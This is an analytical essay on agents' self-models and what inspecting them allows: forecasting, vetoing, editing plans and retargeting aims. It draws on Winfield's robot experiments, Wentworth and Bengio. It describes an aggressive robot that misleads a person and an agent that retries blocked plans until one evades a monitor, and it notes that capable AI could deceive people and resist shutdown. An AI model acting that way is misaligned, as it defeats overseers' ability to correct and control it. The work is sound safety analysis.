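Self-modelling might also make an agent easier for other people to understand. Vickram Premakumar and colleagues, in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems* (2024), trained networks to classify handwritten digits, small photographs and film reviews while also predicting some of their own activations. Training minimised a combined error:

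*total error = classification error + w × average of (predicted activation − actual activation)²*

The weight *w* sets how much the self-prediction matters. Networks trained this way became simpler by two measures. Their weights were less spread out, and they scored lower on the real log canonical threshold, which roughly measures how many parameters a network is effectively using. Both effects grew with *w*.

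A network that predicts its own activations can reduce its error by getting better at predicting or by becoming easier to predict. Suppose an activation is 2 for half of the inputs and 8 for the other half. A constant guess of 5 has an average squared error of 9. If training changes the two values to 4 and 6, the same guess has an error of 1, even though the network has not become better at predicting. Premakumar and colleagues conclude that self-modelling restructures a network to be easier to predict, and suggest that it could also make an agent easier for others to model.

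They did not test whether people could understand the simpler networks any better, and a simple network can still have activations that nobody can label. The networks were also classifiers, so they had no plans to inspect. Farrell, Ziman and Graziano came closer to the question in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), where they gave networks a model of their own attention, meaning the parts of the input each network weighted most. Other networks could then classify that attention more accurately, and pairs of networks did better at a joint painting task. The study did not test human readers, and it covered attention but not intentions.

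### Whether safe robots need a self-model

Winfield argues that robots need self-models to keep people safe. Designers usually try to list all the hazards a robot could meet and build in protection against each. He thinks this is unrealistic for a robot that works among people, because nobody can foresee every hazard. A robot with a simulation of itself and its surroundings can instead look for hazards as it operates. He suggests that safe robots "may not be achievable at all" without some form of self-awareness like this.

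He means only a practical kind of self-awareness, and says that his robot would not be sentient or recognise itself in a mirror. Even so, his argument supports only a weaker conclusion, that a self-model can help with unexpected hazards if the robot can detect them and simulate their effects. Making a robot slow, soft and light could also make it safer. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield himself describes robots that stop whenever a person walks in front of them, which they can do without predicting the consequences of their own actions. The argument is more convincing for robots that have to intervene to keep people safe, such as by heading off someone who is walking towards a hole.

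Winfield also writes that a safety system is worthless unless engineers can formally show that it is safe. His own proposal has not met this standard, since he accepts that engineers might not be able to validate the whole robot.

His robot also doesn't understand itself in McCarthy's sense. It weighs the consequences of its actions but cannot justify its decisions afterwards, so he calls it an "ethical zombie". An engineer with the table of predicted outcomes could explain that the robot bumped into someone because she was about to fall. The robot acted on the same predictions but has no way to form that explanation.

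### One self-model, three aims

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) showed in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* that a robot can use the same self-model to help people or to harm them. They used two humanoid robots, one standing in for a person. The arena had two buttons, only one of which was correct. The assistant robot knew which it was, but the "person" did not and headed for one of them.

About once a second, the assistant considered five actions: doing nothing, going to either button, or pointing to either button. It worked out from the person's direction which button she was approaching, and then predicted where both of them would end up after each action. It assumed that she would go to any button it pointed at. The program scored each predicted outcome by the distance *d*, in metres, between her final position and the wrong button:

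*q = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))*

The score is about 0.08 if she ends up on the wrong button (*d* = 0) and almost 1 if she is a metre or more away from it. The program scored the robot's own final position in the same way.

The helpful robot chose the action with the highest score for the person. When she headed for the wrong button, it waved its arms to point out the correct one, and otherwise it left her alone. Vanderelst and Winfield then changed a single line of code so that only the robot's own score counted. It now went to the correct button itself, and blocked her if she was going there too. In a third version, they put a minus sign in front of the person's score. These are the approximate scores for three of the robot's actions when she is already heading for the correct button:

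| Robot's action | Predicted result for the person | Score, helpful robot | Score, aggressive robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Correct button | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Point to the correct button | Correct button | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Point to the wrong button | Wrong button | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The aggressive robot pointed to the wrong button because that action had the highest score in its column, −0.08. It did nothing if she was already going to the wrong button.

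An inspector who read only the predicted results could not tell the helpful robot from the aggressive one. She would have to read the line that turns the predictions into a score. The experiment shows that a self-model does not make a robot safe, because the same accurate predictions can be used to help someone or to harm her. It leaves open whether safety *requires* a self-model, which is the question Winfield's argument addresses.

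The demonstration repeated each case only three times, and its "person" was programmed to follow the robot's advice. A real person might stop trusting the aggressive robot after losing twice. Vanderelst and Winfield call the result hardly surprising, but in the 2018 version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* they conclude that the risk of tampering raises serious doubts about whether safety-critical robots such as driverless cars should make ethical decisions at all.

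Vanderelst and Winfield worry about dishonest manufacturers, users who choose bad settings and, most of all, hackers who could turn a whole fleet of cars into weapons. They argue that a robot with explicit ethics is especially vulnerable because a few rules control its behaviour. That concentration also makes the rules easy to audit. Scattering them through the program would make an attack harder to carry out, but also harder for an honest engineer to notice. Encrypting the rules or checking them against a secure server would help, but someone could steal the keys, so Vanderelst and Winfield also look to law and regulation.

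### Forecasting an action and vetoing it

The experiment shows why "control" is too vague a word for what inspection gives people. Someone who can read an agent's self-model might be able to forecast an action, veto it, edit the plan behind it, or change the aim that produces the plans.

Forecasting requires the least. The inspector needs a reading that she can take before the agent acts and that reliably predicts the action. What she reads need not help cause the action, so even the lamp on the robot's roof would be enough, as long as she checked after any retraining that it still predicted what the robot would do.

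To veto an action, she also needs a way to stop it in time, a standard for which actions are harmful, and a safe alternative for the agent. Cutting the motors may be safe in a corridor but dangerous on a ramp. Her reader must also be accurate enough for people to keep using it. Suppose an agent produces 10,000 plans, of which 20 are harmful, and the reader catches 90 per cent of the harmful plans and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others.

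| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **20 harmful plans** | 18 | 2 |
| **9,980 harmless plans** | About 200 | About 9,780 |

The veto cuts the number of harmful plans that go ahead from 20 to 2. But about 11 of every 12 flagged plans are harmless. At ten minutes per plan, a person would need 36 hours to review all the flagged plans, and she may start approving them without much thought. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would leave only about 10 false alarms and make nearly two thirds of the flags correct.

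The 90 per cent figure also assumes that the agent does not respond to the veto. Suppose it tries a new version of a harmful plan each time the reader blocks one, and each version independently has a 10 per cent chance of getting through. After seven attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. An agent that learned what the reader misses would need fewer attempts. The inspector should therefore treat a blocked plan as a reason to investigate the agent. The reader may also get worse as models change, as OpenAI found when GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning became less useful for monitoring.

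### Editing a plan and changing an aim

Editing an agent's plan changes its behavior only if the agent uses the plan to choose its actions. The edit also has to last. Researchers could redirect the Sokoban agent by rewriting its plan, but the network tended to repair the plan when they stopped. An agent whose aim hasn't changed still has reason to return to its original plan. The editor must also predict for herself what the new plan will do, because a route that avoids one person may lead the robot into another.

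Changing a system's aim could remove the cause of the problem. John Wentworth proposed a way to do this for trained networks in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget The Search* (2022). He assumes that a capable system will contain a general-purpose search process, which can find plans for many goals. He also assumes that the system will have an internal concept of something people would want it to aim for, such as what its user intends. Researchers would find both and make the concept the target of the search.

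In the delivery robot, Wentworth's proposal might mean finding where the planner stores its destination and replacing "loading bay" with "charging station". The robot would then use what it knows about corridors and its own width to reach the new goal. The proposal is appealing because nobody has to define "what the user intends", since the system has already learned a definition. Vanderelst and Winfield's robot shows how much a change of aim can alter behaviour when programmers have put the aim in a single line of code, but also that the same procedure can replace a good aim with a bad one.

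A trained network may not have a single place where its goal can be changed. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Ulisse Mini and colleagues looked for one in a network that had learned to find cheese in a maze. They identified eleven channels that tracked the cheese's location. Changing these channels could send the network towards other places, but this gave them only partial control, because the network had several context-dependent goals and represented the cheese's location redundantly. In a more capable agent, researchers who changed one copy of a target might leave others in place.

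Even if there is one target, the system's concept of what the user intends may not be good enough. Alex Turner's *Don't Align Agents to Evaluations of Plans* (2022) argues against building agents that search for the plan an evaluator rates most highly, because a powerful search would find plans that exploit the evaluator's mistakes. The objection applies to retargeting if the concept works as this kind of evaluator. For example, a concept that reliably distinguishes helpful from harmful plans in ordinary cases may give its highest score to a plan unlike anything in the training data. A defender of retargeting could reply that a capable system might recognise that its concept is unreliable in such cases and avoid them. But then researchers would also have to find and preserve the part of the system that does this.

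Of the four powers, changing the agent's aim requires the most beyond a readable self-model. The inspector has to find everything that sets the agent's direction, replace it with a representation that stays sound under strong optimization by the agent's search, and protect that representation from later training and from other people. A self-model that describes only the agent's body and possible actions won't help her do any of this.

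### Doing without an agent

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues argue that it would be safer not to build such agents, because a highly capable AI with goals of its own could deceive people and resist being shut down. On this view, a good self-model may increase the danger. An agent that represents itself as something people can test, retrain or switch off could use that information to stop them, even if its builders gave it the self-model to make it easier to inspect.

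They propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One part generates theories to explain what people have observed, and another answers questions by using those theories and taking account of the uncertainty between them. Suppose someone asks whether a robot's next action will injure anyone. A theory with a probability of 70 per cent puts the risk at 1 per cent, and a rival with a probability of 30 per cent puts it at 20 per cent. The combined answer is:

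*0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.067*

A guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 5 per cent would block this one, but would have allowed it if the system had relied only on its top-ranked theory.

One reply is that people will build agents anyway. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that agents will be more useful than systems that only give advice, and that they will also become more intelligent because they can choose which information to gather and which calculations to run. Companies' rapid adoption of coding agents supports the claim about usefulness. It is easy to turn a good question-answering system into an agent. A short program could repeatedly query the system for the action most likely to achieve some goal, then carry out that action. The combination would have a goal even if the system alone had none, so Bengio and colleagues' proposal depends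 on people limiting how others can use the system.

A system that only makes predictions may also need to represent itself to some extent. If it predicts heavy traffic on a road and drivers read the prediction, they may avoid the road and make the prediction wrong. To be accurate, the system would have to account for the effect of its own answer, and it might then be able to choose among several answers that would each come true if drivers read them. Its designers could avoid this by asking what would happen if nobody read the answer, but that prediction would be less useful to the drivers.

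Bengio and colleagues suggest using a Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents that other people build. The guardrail would benefit from being able to read the agent's self-model, though it would not need one of its own. If it saw only one proposed action at a time, it might approve orders for two chemicals on different days because each is harmless alone. If it could read the agent's plan, it could judge what the agent meant to do with both.
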